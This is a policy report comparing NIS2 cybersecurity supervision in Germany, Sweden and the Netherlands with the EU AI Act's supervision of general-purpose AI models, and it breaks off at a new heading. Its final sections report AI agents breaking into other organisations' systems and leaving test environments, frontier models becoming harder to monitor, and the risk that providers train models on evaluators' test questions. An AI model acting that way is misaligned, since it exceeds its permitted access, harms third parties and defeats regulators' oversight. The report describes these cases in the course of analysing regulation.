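Another survey asked companies whether NIS1's extra security requirements had affected them. Among operators of essential services, 37 per cent said they had, compared with 22 per cent of digital service providers. If closer supervision makes companies take rules more seriously, one would expect a difference in this direction. However, only nine digital service providers answered, so the 22 per cent represents two companies.

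The low response may be a result of light supervision. *Closing Workshop Consultation Results* (2020), slides from a study that supported the Commission's review, lists the providers' few answers among the study's limitations and suggests the light-touch approach as a possible cause. Companies that never hear from a supervisor may see little reason to help one. If so, an authority that leaves a class of companies alone also gets less information from them about whether it should.

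The evidence that legal duties affect spending is somewhat better. The Commission cites a 2020 survey of 450 respondents by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which companies named regulatory compliance as the leading reason for their security spending, ahead of reducing incidents and breaches. That supports giving important entities binding duties, but it does not show whether they would spend less if no one checked. Money spent to satisfy a regulator also may not go where attackers are most likely to strike.

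The Commission also observed that authorities in some well-resourced countries offered companies scans for weaknesses, which built trust and gave the companies more reason to comply. Voluntary scans can help even companies that nobody suspects, but the companies that most need a scan may be the least likely to ask for one.

NIS2 allows authorities to gather better evidence on how checks affect the security of essential entities. An authority that picks low-risk essential entities at random for checks could later compare their security with that of similar entities it did not pick, as Levine and his colleagues did with workplaces. Twelve checks a year, as in the invented programme, would be far too few to detect an effect of the size found in California, so several countries would have to pool their results. Authorities could not run the same comparison on important entities using only the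 powers in Article 33.

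## How do national laws apply the split, and what have supervisors done so far?

Few countries have applied NIS2 long enough to learn much from supervising essential or important entities. Germany's law took effect on 6 December 2025 and Sweden's on 15 January 2026. The Dutch Cybersecurity Act followed on 15 August 2026, a month after the European Commission took the Netherlands to court over the delay. France, Spain and Ireland still had no law implementing NIS2 in late November, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026), an article for company lawyers.

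Under German, Swedish and Dutch law, authorities can act against important entities only when there is some sign of a breach. The laws differ in how strong that sign must be, what companies have to document and who supervises them.

### Audits without a timetable

Neither the Swedish nor the Dutch Act puts essential entities on a fixed audit cycle. The Swedish Act, published in Svensk författningssamling, allows an authority to carry out regular security audits of essential entities or have an independent body do so, but it does not require audits or set an interval for them.

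More detailed Swedish rules on audits and scans took effect on 1 October 2026. They govern how authorities use these tools and do not require companies to commission audits themselves (Mondaq, 2026). Before a scan, the authority must select companies by risk. Unless there are special reasons not to, it must also work out with the company how the scan could affect its operations and plan for interruptions.

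In the Netherlands, an authority can order an essential entity to have an independent expert examine its compliance, hand over the results and carry out the expert's recommendations. The Act gives authorities the same power over important entities in almost the same words, and it does not distinguish between regular, targeted and ad hoc audits (Staatsblad, 2026). As under the directive, the audited entity normally pays, while the authority always pays for a security scan.

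The directive also sets no audit interval, so it permits both designs. The water utility with 900 staff could therefore wait years for an audit in either country. Under the Dutch Act, its position differs from the food manufacturer's mainly because of Article 81, which makes the powers over important entities depend on a trigger.

### Three versions of the trigger

| Country | What the authority needs | What it may then do to an important entity |
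|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Reason to assume that the entity is not complying | Demand documents, enter premises, order a targeted audit, run a security scan |
| Netherlands | Evidence, an indication or information about a possible infringement | Run a security scan, order an audit, give binding instructions, order publication of an infringement, impose a fine |
| Germany | Facts that justify the assumption that the entity is not meeting certain duties, or not meeting them properly | Check compliance and take the measures in § 61 of the BSI Act |

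The Dutch legislators copied the directive's three terms almost word for word. The German wording, reproduced online in LexMea's *§ 62 BSIG 2025* (2025), appears to set the highest threshold because it requires facts.

Suppose an anonymous email claims that the food manufacturer's engineers log in from home with only a password. In the Netherlands, the email would be enough for the authority to act, because it is information about a possible infringement. A Swedish authority would probably have reason to assume a breach if the email gave details that an outsider could not easily invent. In Germany, the manufacturer could argue that an unsupported claim is not a fact, and the authority would have a stronger case if the sender had attached a screenshot of the login page. Courts may bring the three tests closer together, since all of them implement the same article of the directive.

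The German provision also covers fewer breaches. § 62 refers to the duties on security measures, incident reporting and management training. It does not refer to the duty to register, so the German authority could not open a check under § 62 merely because an important entity was missing from its register. In Sweden and the Netherlands, the trigger covers almost any breach of each country's Act, including a failure to register.

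The Dutch Act may leave a gap in its limits on supervision without evidence of a breach. Article 81 restricts the powers in Articles 82 to 87, which include scans, audits and fines. It does not mention the general powers that supervising officials have under Dutch administrative law, such as demanding information and entering business premises. Read literally, the Act would let an official ask the food manufacturer for its backup policy without any sign of a breach, but the authority would need such a sign before it could order an audit or impose a fine.

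That reading conflicts with Article 33 of NIS2, which treats information requests to important entities as ex post measures, and a Dutch court might well reject it. The Swedish Act avoids the problem by expressly applying its test to demands for documents and to visits.

An authority also has to hear about possible breaches. The directive left open whether incident reports must go to both the CSIRT and the competent authority. Dutch entities must send them to both, so the supervisor does not depend on the CSIRT to pass them on. In practice, according to Legal 500, entities report to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, and the authorities receive the reports through it. Dutch supervisors should therefore receive evidence that can trigger supervision of important entities more reliably than supervisors in a country where reports may stop at the CSIRT.

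### Different duties for the two classes

NIS2 gives essential and important entities the same security duties. The German government's bill, published by the Bundestag, adopts the directive's list of minimum measures but varies their intensity by category of entity to keep them proportionate.

This may change little in practice, because a company's size and exposure to risk already affect how much it has to do under the directive. But an entity's class is only a rough guide to its size and exposure. In Germany, an important entity that is highly exposed to risk could argue that its class entitles it to do less, an argument the directive does not support.

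Sweden and the Netherlands have narrowed another difference between essential and important entities. Under Recital 122, important entities do not have to document their compliance systematically. The Swedish rules in force since October 2026 require companies to write an action plan that lists each chosen measure, the risks it addresses, the role responsible for it, and the date by which it should be in place. Companies must also consider which records to keep for supervision. Mondaq's summary describes no exemption for important entities, though companies that work only in certain sectors, such as digital infrastructure and postal services, only have to follow the rules on management training.

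In the Netherlands, companies must apply their risk management policies "demonstrably", according to Legal 500. Each board member must also hold a certificate showing that they attended cybersecurity training, and must be able to prove that they keep their knowledge up to date. Board members have two years to meet these requirements, which apply to both essential and important entities.

An authority that opens a case against a Swedish or Dutch food manufacturer should therefore find more documents than the directive alone guarantees. It could check when the manufacturer planned to separate its backups from its network and who was responsible. This makes ex post supervision more effective, but important entities lose some of the relief from paperwork that was meant to justify the lighter regime.

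### The last resort in Sweden and the Netherlands

National law has also partly clarified NIS2's rules on which other measures must fail before an authority may act against a company's managers.

Under Article 76 of the Dutch Act, the authority can ask a civil court to suspend one or more members of an essential entity's board until the entity complies. The authority must first have tried every measure on a list that includes warnings and instructions but not fines, or have tried at least one and concluded that the rest would not work either. The entity must then have missed a final deadline. The suspension appears in the public trade register.

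In Sweden, the supervisory authority must apply to an administrative court to ban a manager. It must prove that the company ignored an earlier order over a serious breach and that the manager caused the breach deliberately or through gross negligence. A ban lasts between one and three years, but the court must lift it if the conditions for it no longer apply.

If the water utility ignored an order to install multi-factor authentication because its board would not approve the money, a Dutch court could suspend board members to get the system installed. A Swedish court would first ask whether the manager was personally to blame, and a chief executive who had argued for the money but been refused would have a good defence. The Dutch measure is better suited to forcing a company to comply, while the Swedish one is better suited to punishing whoever was responsible. Neither country's Act provides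 such a measure against the managers of important entities.

Under another Swedish rule, an authority can fine a company only if the company has had the chance to comment within two years of the infringement. If the food manufacturer failed to report an attack and the authority heard about it three years later, it would be too late to fine the manufacturer. For a fault that continues, such as storing backups on the wrong network, the time limit presumably does not protect the company while the fault lasts. Breaches are more likely to stay hidden for two years at companies that nobody inspects, so the limit may favour important entities, which are supervised more lightly than essential ones.

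### Registration in Germany

Authorities have first had to find out whom they supervise. Germany has published the most figures on this. Companies had to register with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) by 6 March 2026, and the government estimated that the law would cover about 29,850 of them.

| Date | Registered entities | Share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the deadline | 4,856 | 16 per cent |
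| The deadline, 6 March 2026 | About 11,500 | 39 per cent |
| Early December 2026 | 20,141 | 67 per cent |

The earliest figure comes from the government's answer to a parliamentary question from the Greens, which the news agency dpa reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Cybersicherheit* (2026). In a second dpa report, also published as Rhein-Zeitung's *Cybersicherheit*, a BSI spokeswoman gave the figure for the deadline and added that more than 4,000 registrations had arrived in the final week. *Ein Jahr NIS-2* (Löw, 2026) gives the December figure and says that companies that missed their duty to register must expect fines.

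Some of the delay had practical causes. The BSI's registration portal opened on 6 January, so companies had only two months to register. They also needed an electronic certificate that could take five to ten working days to obtain, according to *NIS-2 Registrierung 2026* (2026), an article in the German online magazine digital-magazin.de. The BSI does not tell companies that the law applies to them, and the article suggests that many did not know. It also suggests that some were put off by the duties that follow registration.

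The missing third may not exist, however. The estimate of 29,850 was a forecast, and on the day of the deadline the BSI declined to assess the figures. In August, Born wrote on his technology blog that the registration gap seemed to have existed only on paper (*Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz*, 2026). The number of entities that had failed to register by December was below 2,000 if the law covers 22,000, and about 9,700 if the government's estimate was right. The BSI's threat of fines suggests that it thinks at least some companies have failed to register.

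Comparing the two later figures gives a firmer result, because it does not depend on the estimate. About 8,600 entities, or 43 per cent of those on the German register in December, registered after the deadline. A few may have grown or changed their business since March, but most were presumably late in meeting one of the simplest duties in the law.

The German experience is also a reason to be cautious about other countries' forecasts. The Dutch Act covers an estimated 8,100 organisations as well as government bodies. If few register, companies may be ignoring the law, or the forecast may have been too high.

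Authorities cannot plan checks of companies that have not registered. They can still act on a report about one, but a CSIRT has no address to send warnings to and may not know which systems to scan. Unregistered companies are also unlikely to be typical. A company that does not know about NIS2 has probably not trained its directors or prepared to report incidents within 24 hours, so checks of registered companies may give too favourable a picture of the whole class.

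Even so, the BSI knows far more about whom it supervises than most authorities knew about their digital service providers under NIS1.

The maximum penalty for failing to register in the Netherlands is EUR 1 million, for both essential and important entities. Sweden's maximum for companies is much higher, the same as for inadequate security. Germany's BSI can fine a company for failing to register and also impose penalty payments to force it to do so.

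### Sweden's first eight months

Early supervision in Sweden has also mostly concerned registration. The law firm Vinge (2026) reviewed supervision under the new Act, and during the summer its lawyers asked the supervisory authorities for copies of their decisions.

Sweden divides supervision among 13 authorities, most of which already oversaw a particular sector. The official inquiry that prepared the law, SOU (2024), wanted to use the expertise of existing supervisors as far as possible and proposed adding five, four of them county administrative boards. The final number of county boards is six.

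Vinge found that five of the 13 authorities had opened cases or taken decisions under the Act.

| Authority | Activity | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish Transport Agency | 16 cases | 14 on registration, two on incident reporting | Orders to provide information in all 16 |
| County Administrative Board of Norrbotten | Nine decisions | Five on registration, four after operators reported incidents | Five orders to submit documents, four cases closed without further action |
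| County Administrative Board of Skåne | Four cases | Municipalities' security work, in the two decisions that Vinge read | Both of those cases closed without further action |
| County Administrative Board of Västra Götaland | Two cases | Municipalities | Remarks in both |
| Swedish Food Agency | Information requests to 98 operators | Registration | The aim was to establish whether they had met the duty to register |

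The other eight had taken no decisions under the Act: the Energy Agency, the Financial Supervisory Authority, the Health and Social Care Inspectorate, the Medical Products Agency, the Post and Telecom Authority, and the county boards of Stockholm, Örebro and Östergötland. However, the Post and Telecom Authority had carried out checks under the EU's rules on electronic trust services, and these checks partly test compliance with the security duties in Article 21 of NIS2.

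These figures reflect the position when Vinge made its enquiries, and Vinge does not claim that they are complete. Authorities may have opened more cases since, and some of the material is confidential. Vinge also did not read every decision. For example, it reviewed two of the Transport Agency's 16. In one, the agency ordered an operator to explain why it had not registered, and in the other it demanded a missing final or status report after an incident. In both, the agency warned that a further order might carry a conditional fine, which the operator would have to pay only if it disobeyed.

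The first four authorities in the table had 31 cases in total, counting each Norrbotten decision as one case. At least 25 concerned registration or incident reports, so at most six concerned security measures.

A missing registration is an obvious place for a new supervisor to start, because the authority can find it without a site visit, by comparing the register with what it already knows about a sector, and there is little room for dispute. The county board of Norrbotten did roughly this when it identified organisations in its area from which no registration had arrived and then ordered them to submit documents.

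The Food Agency's letters show how such work fits the rules for important entities, which include most food companies. If the agency believes that NIS2 covers a manufacturer that is not on the register, it has reason to assume that the manufacturer has broken the rules. It can therefore write to many important entities at once, as long as it has such a reason for each. It would not have such a reason for each manufacturer if it sent out a compulsory questionnaire about backups. Answers about registration will not reveal whether anyone has tested the backups.

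### What happened to operators who reported incidents

The four cases that the Norrbotten county board closed all began with an operator reporting a significant incident, and the board took no further action in any of them. These outcomes are relevant to the worry that a frank incident report will lead to punishment.

Under the Swedish Act, the authority must intervene when an operator has neglected its duties, unless another supervisor has already done enough. The mildest intervention is a remark. The board did not issue even a remark in any of the four cases, so it presumably found no breach.

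Four cases are too few to show how Swedish authorities generally treat such reports, and nobody outside the board can tell how closely it examined the causes. The cases do show that reporting can lead to a supervisory case, which some companies will dislike even if no action follows. They also show that incident reports reach at least one Swedish supervisor. During the consultation on the law, the agency Tillväxtverket had worried that they might not. That concern remains because, since July 2026, operators have sent their reports to the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Sweden's signals intelligence agency and separate from the supervisors.

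### Reading documents at a desk

Where Swedish authorities did examine security measures, they mostly relied on information from the operators. The county board of Skåne asked municipalities about their risk analysis, basic cyber hygiene, incident handling and suppliers. Vinge read the decisions in two of these cases, and the board had closed both after receiving the information.

The county board of Västra Götaland issued remarks to two municipalities, so it must have found some shortcoming in each. It did not examine the content of their policy documents in detail. The nature of the shortcomings is not entirely clear because part of the material is confidential.

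A desk review can show that a municipality has a policy on remote access and that someone approved it. It is much less likely to reveal that engineers still log in with only a password, because a municipality that knew this would probably have fixed it or left it out of its answer. Inspectors on site could watch an engineer log in. The Swedish reviews therefore give some information about whether municipalities have organised their security work, but very little about how secure their systems are.

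### No audits, scans or fines

As far as Vinge could tell from the documents it reviewed, no Swedish authority had carried out a security audit or security scan. None had imposed an administrative fine in the cases Vinge examined.

The absence of audits and scans is weak evidence of whether authorities will use them. Authorities had been able to carry them out since January, but the detailed rules took effect only in October, and there was good reason to wait for them. The same applies to checks of security measures, because more precise requirements also came into force in October. Before then, an authority would have had to argue from the Act's general wording that a particular measure was inadequate.

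The absence of fines is even less surprising. The new Act covers only breaches after 15 January, and the old law still applies to earlier ones. The authority then has to learn of the breach, ask for information, consider the answer and give the operator a chance to comment. In the invented case of the food manufacturer, almost four months passed between the first newspaper report and the order, even though the authority worked quickly and the manufacturer cooperated.

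Later counts of fines will need careful reading too. A Swedish authority can attach a conditional fine to an order, but if it asks a court to make the operator pay, it cannot also impose an administrative fine for the same breach. An authority that prefers conditional fines might therefore put considerable financial pressure on companies while reporting no administrative fines. In the Netherlands, a fine has no effect until the decision is final, so a company that appeals may not pay for years.

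The difference between the authorities needs more explanation. Vinge calls it marked and suggests it may have several causes, including the novelty of the rules. Inexperience as a supervisor does not seem to be a main cause, since three of the five active authorities were county boards that the inquiry had proposed as new supervisors, while several long-established sector authorities had taken no decisions.

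Funding alone does not explain the pattern either. Telecoms operators have to pay annual fees that cover the cost of supervising them under the Act, yet the Post and Telecom Authority was among the eight without a decision. Its checks under the trust services rules show that an authority can be active without appearing in these figures. Knowing how many inspectors each authority has and how many entities it supervises would help to distinguish a lack of staff from a lack of interest.

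Sweden divides supervision among 13 authorities, so a company's sector and location may matter more than its class. A municipality in Skåne might already have answered questions about its suppliers, while an essential entity in the energy sector had heard nothing from its supervisor under the Act. Germany's § 62 gives the power over important entities to one federal office, which should make practice more consistent. In the Netherlands, ministries are the competent authorities for their own sectors, so supervision may vary there much as it does in Sweden.

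### Which regime produced the cases?

Vinge's figures do not divide the cases by class, so they cannot show whether Swedish authorities treat essential and important entities differently in practice. Most of the security checks seem to have involved essential entities, since most of the organisations examined were public bodies. Under the Swedish Act, central government agencies are always essential, and so are municipalities above the ceiling for medium-sized enterprises. Most municipalities presumably exceed that ceiling. If the entities checked were essential, the boards in Skåne and Västra Götaland would not have needed any sign of a breach before asking about security.

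The review therefore contains no clear example of the kind of case ex post supervision is meant for, in which an authority investigates an important entity after a report of weak security. Authorities may have received no such reports or set them aside, or the cases may be among those that Vinge could not see. If nobody reports weak security, the lighter regime lacks the information it depends on. If authorities receive reports but do not follow them up, they may need more staff or clearer priorities.

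To find out, Swedish authorities would have to publish how many reports they receive about important entities, where the reports come from, how many lead to a case and how many of those cases reveal a breach. They would also have to record how often unprompted checks of essential entities find a serious fault. If random checks of essential entities regularly found faults that no employee, customer or newspaper had reported, it would be reasonable to suspect that similar faults were going unnoticed at important ones.

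## How does the EU AI Act supervise models with and without systemic risk?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides general-purpose AI models into those with systemic risk and those without, here called ordinary models. Providers of systemic-risk models have extra duties, but the supervisor has largely the same powers over every provider. NIS2, by contrast, gives essential and important entities the same security duties but has authorities supervise them differently.

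The Act is a regulation, so it applies in all member states without transposition. The AI Office within the European Commission alone supervises all providers of these models. A model provider faces the same rules in Sweden as in Germany, whereas the food manufacturer's position under NIS2 could depend on how its country had worded the trigger.

### Which models carry systemic risk

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XIII*, excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

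According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model enters the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers).

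A common rule of thumb for estimating this figure is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. Two invented providers show the result:

| Provider | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Presumed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | Ordinary |
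| Laboratory | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Systemic risk |

The threshold applies to the total compute used to train a model. If the start-up trained the same model on another 50 trillion tokens, the total would reach about 1.08 × 10^25 floating-point operations and the presumption would apply. The AI Act classifies each model separately, so the laboratory may also have models without systemic risk, whereas NIS2 classifies a whole organisation.

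According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead. If the laboratory commits in March to a run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations that will end in September, it should notify the Commission by April, before the model is finished.

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria in Annex XIII include a model's number of users, so the Commission could place the start-up's model in the stricter class because many people use it.

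A provider may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The electricity supplier with 300 staff has no such option under NIS2, even if its failure would do little harm. The Commission can also change the compute threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council blocks it. The Commission cannot change the NIS2 size threshold this way.

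The Commission does not appear to have published how many companies provide models with systemic risk, although Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of those models. It sent information requests to more than 30 companies in August 2026, but some of them provide only models without systemic risk.

### Different duties

Article 53 sets duties for all providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds more for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* divides the duties in the same way.

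| Duty | Ordinary model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model's class | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | Yes |
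| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against attack | No | Yes |

The open-source exception covers models whose parameters are public and whose licence lets anyone use, change and share them. If the start-up released its model this way, it would need only the copyright policy and the training summary. The laboratory would still have every duty in the table if it released its model on the same terms.

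Unlike the food manufacturer in NIS2's lighter class, the start-up has no duty under the AI Act to protect its systems or report serious incidents. If thieves copied its unreleased model, it would not have to tell the AI Office, though another law might require it to report the theft elsewhere.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A systemic-risk model from early 2025 may therefore still be in its transition period, while a successor released after August 2025 must already comply.

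### What providers send without a request

Article 55 does not explain in detail how to assess a risk or how quickly to report an incident. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show compliance, has a safety and security chapter for this purpose. Under that chapter, as published in July 2025, signatories send the AI Office the following:

| Document | Deadline |
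|---|---|
| Framework describing how the company assesses and limits systemic risks | Five business days after the company confirms or updates it |
| Report on each systemic-risk model, with its risk assessment and safeguards | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report at once |
| Incident report: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
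| Incident report: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | Five days |
| Incident report: a person's death | Ten days |
| Incident report: other serious harm, for example to health or property | 15 days |

The incident deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. They are longer than the 24 hours NIS2 allows for an early warning, but it may take longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death than to notice that a server has stopped.

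The AI Office therefore receives a risk assessment for each of the laboratory's systemic-risk models around the time of release, whereas the water utility handed over its risk analysis only when the authority asked for it. As with ex ante supervision under NIS2, the laboratory does not have to wait for approval.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign the Code still has the duties in Article 55 and must show compliance in another way.

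A provider that has not signed the code of practice may also face closer supervision. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, and other providers more information requests. Two providers in the same class may therefore receive different treatment because only one of them signed.

### Powers over both classes

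Articles 89 to 93 contain the supervisory powers, and Article 101 covers fines.

| Power | Ordinary model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor compliance and receive complaints from companies that build on the model (Article 89) | Yes | Yes |
| Act on a qualified alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Yes | Yes |
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model to check compliance (Article 92(1)(a)) | If the information is insufficient | If the information is insufficient |
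| Evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks (Article 92(1)(b)) | No | Yes |
| Require the provider to comply (Article 93) | Yes | Yes |
| Require the provider to mitigate a systemic risk (Article 93) | Only if an evaluation raises serious concern about one | If an evaluation raises serious concern about one |
| Make a provider's offer to reduce systemic risk binding (Article 93) | No | Yes |
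| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Yes | Yes |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | Yes | Yes, with the same ceiling |

#### Requests for information

Under the wording of the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask any provider for the documentation it has to keep, or for further information necessary to assess its compliance, even without any sign of a breach. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request.

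The Commission could therefore ask the start-up for its technical documentation without any complaint or incident, whereas a NIS2 authority could not demand the food manufacturer's security policies in those circumstances. In this respect, the provider of an ordinary model is treated much like an essential entity.

But the Commission can only obtain information that exists. If it asked the start-up for its assessment of systemic risks, the start-up could answer that it had not done one and did not need to. A question about training compute would be more useful, because the answer could show that the start-up had misclassified its model.

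#### Evaluations

In an evaluation, the AI Office or independent experts test the model themselves. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. One, which covers models with and without systemic risk, is to check whether a provider is complying when the information from an Article 91 request is not enough. The AI Office must therefore ask for information before it tests on this ground, but it does not have to suspect a breach.

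The other ground for an evaluation is to investigate systemic risks, and it applies only to systemic-risk models. The AI Office may use this ground "in particular" after a qualified alert, which implies that it can also act without one. It could test whether the laboratory's model helps with cyberattacks even if the laboratory had filed every document on time. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model on either ground.

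The scientific panel can raise an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the stricter class, so it could raise one about the start-up's model. If the Commission then designated the model as having systemic risk, the start-up would take on the duties in Article 55, and the AI Office could investigate the model's systemic risks directly.

#### Corrective measures and fines

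The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall its model, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. NIS2's comparable measure is to suspend an authorisation, and it applies only to essential entities that have already ignored other orders.

The maximum fine is also the same for both classes of model, at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of EUR 2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to EUR 60 million. For entities with the same turnover, NIS2 requires member states to set a maximum of at least EUR 40 million if the entity is essential and EUR 28 million if it is important.

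The fine for ignoring an information request can reach 3 per cent or EUR 15 million, because Article 101 lists unanswered requests together with other infringements under a single ceiling. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives this figure, while Christoph incorrectly gives 1 per cent or EUR 7.5 million. To impose the fine, the Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

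#### How equal is the supervision?

Only two powers in the table are limited to systemic-risk models: investigating systemic risks and making commitments binding. In practice the difference is larger, because the AI Office receives notifications, model reports and incident reports about systemic-risk models without having to use any of its powers. For other models it has to request information, and there is less information available to request.

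The AI Office lacks some tools that NIS2 authorities have. Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for visits to a provider's premises, regular audits or bans on executives. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises under Article 75a, but that power applies to the AI systems the AI Office supervises, which are finished products built on models. Inspectors could therefore visit a laboratory because it runs its own chatbot.

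### The procedural regulation

The European Commission published draft rules for evaluations and fines in March 2026 and adopted them on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

One change from the draft gives providers more time to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reported a minimum of 14 days in the draft, and the final minimum is 21. The answer is still limited to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence.

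The rules on access go well beyond letting an official type questions into a chatbot. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission may ask for:

- the model's source code and weights (its trained parameters)
- access to the infrastructure that hosts it
- the means to inspect and alter its internal state while it runs
- any level of access that the provider gives its own employees

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. Otherwise, the provider could learn the test questions from them and train its model to answer them well.

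When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it has to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in the past 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. Few people can test the most advanced models, and many of them have probably worked with a provider, so automatic disqualification might have left the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint.

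In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, based on an initial view of the evidence, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. For example, if evaluators found that the laboratory had removed a safeguard and that its model now gave workable instructions for attacking hospital networks, the Commission could block the release before deciding on a fine.

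The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the day a continuing infringement stops. If the start-up never publishes its training summary, the period does not begin. An information request restarts the period, normally up to a limit of ten years. This gives the supervisor much more time than the two-year limit in Sweden's NIS2 law.

The regulation has the same procedure for models with and without systemic risk. It mentions systemic risk only once in its rules on proceedings, where a significant change in a model's systemic risks is one of the grounds for reopening a closed case.

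### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year before its powers began, the AI Office received information from providers and discussed it with them in "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and expected to continue them after 2 August, with formal powers available if dialogue was not enough.

Within weeks, the AI Office used its formal power to request information. Mätzler, who represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Office had sent requests to more than 30 companies.

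Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, external testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may lawfully leave a "simple" request unanswered under the rules for AI systems. Under Article 91, however, model providers must supply the information, so a company that relied on the title could be fined.

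The Commission could probably have sent the requests about training data even under NIS2's lighter regime. Anyone can see that a summary is missing, and its absence suggests a breach of duty, which would be enough to justify a request. Broad questions about safety would have been harder to justify, since having an advanced model does not suggest an infringement. For those questions, the AI Office benefited from being able to request information without any sign of an infringement.

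The Commission did not send safety questions to every advanced developer. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that it had already held close dialogue with some of them. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to the dpa report in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

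#### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent the two companies further questions on 6 November, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in Diário de Notícias. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked for information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

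In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists why the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic again. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were doing.

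The AI Office therefore still relied on outside information, despite the extra reporting duties. A laboratory cannot report that an agent has left its test environment if nobody there has noticed. The AI Office could look for such behaviour directly in an evaluation under Article 92, but testing the model might not reveal faults in how the company had set up its own experiments.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were also contesting how far the Act reaches into such experiments. A provider could point to the definition in Article 3(63), which leaves out models used for research and development before release. The Commission could answer that the duty to notify it of a systemic-risk model can arise during training, so the Act applies to some conduct before release. If the model was already on the market when it escaped, the provider's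 argument would be much weaker.

Constantin reported that the AI Office was "investigating" the two companies. On 9 November, Virkkunen spoke only of information requests and said investigations were possible later. By then, the companies had answered the August requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies.

#### Outside sources and pressure to go further

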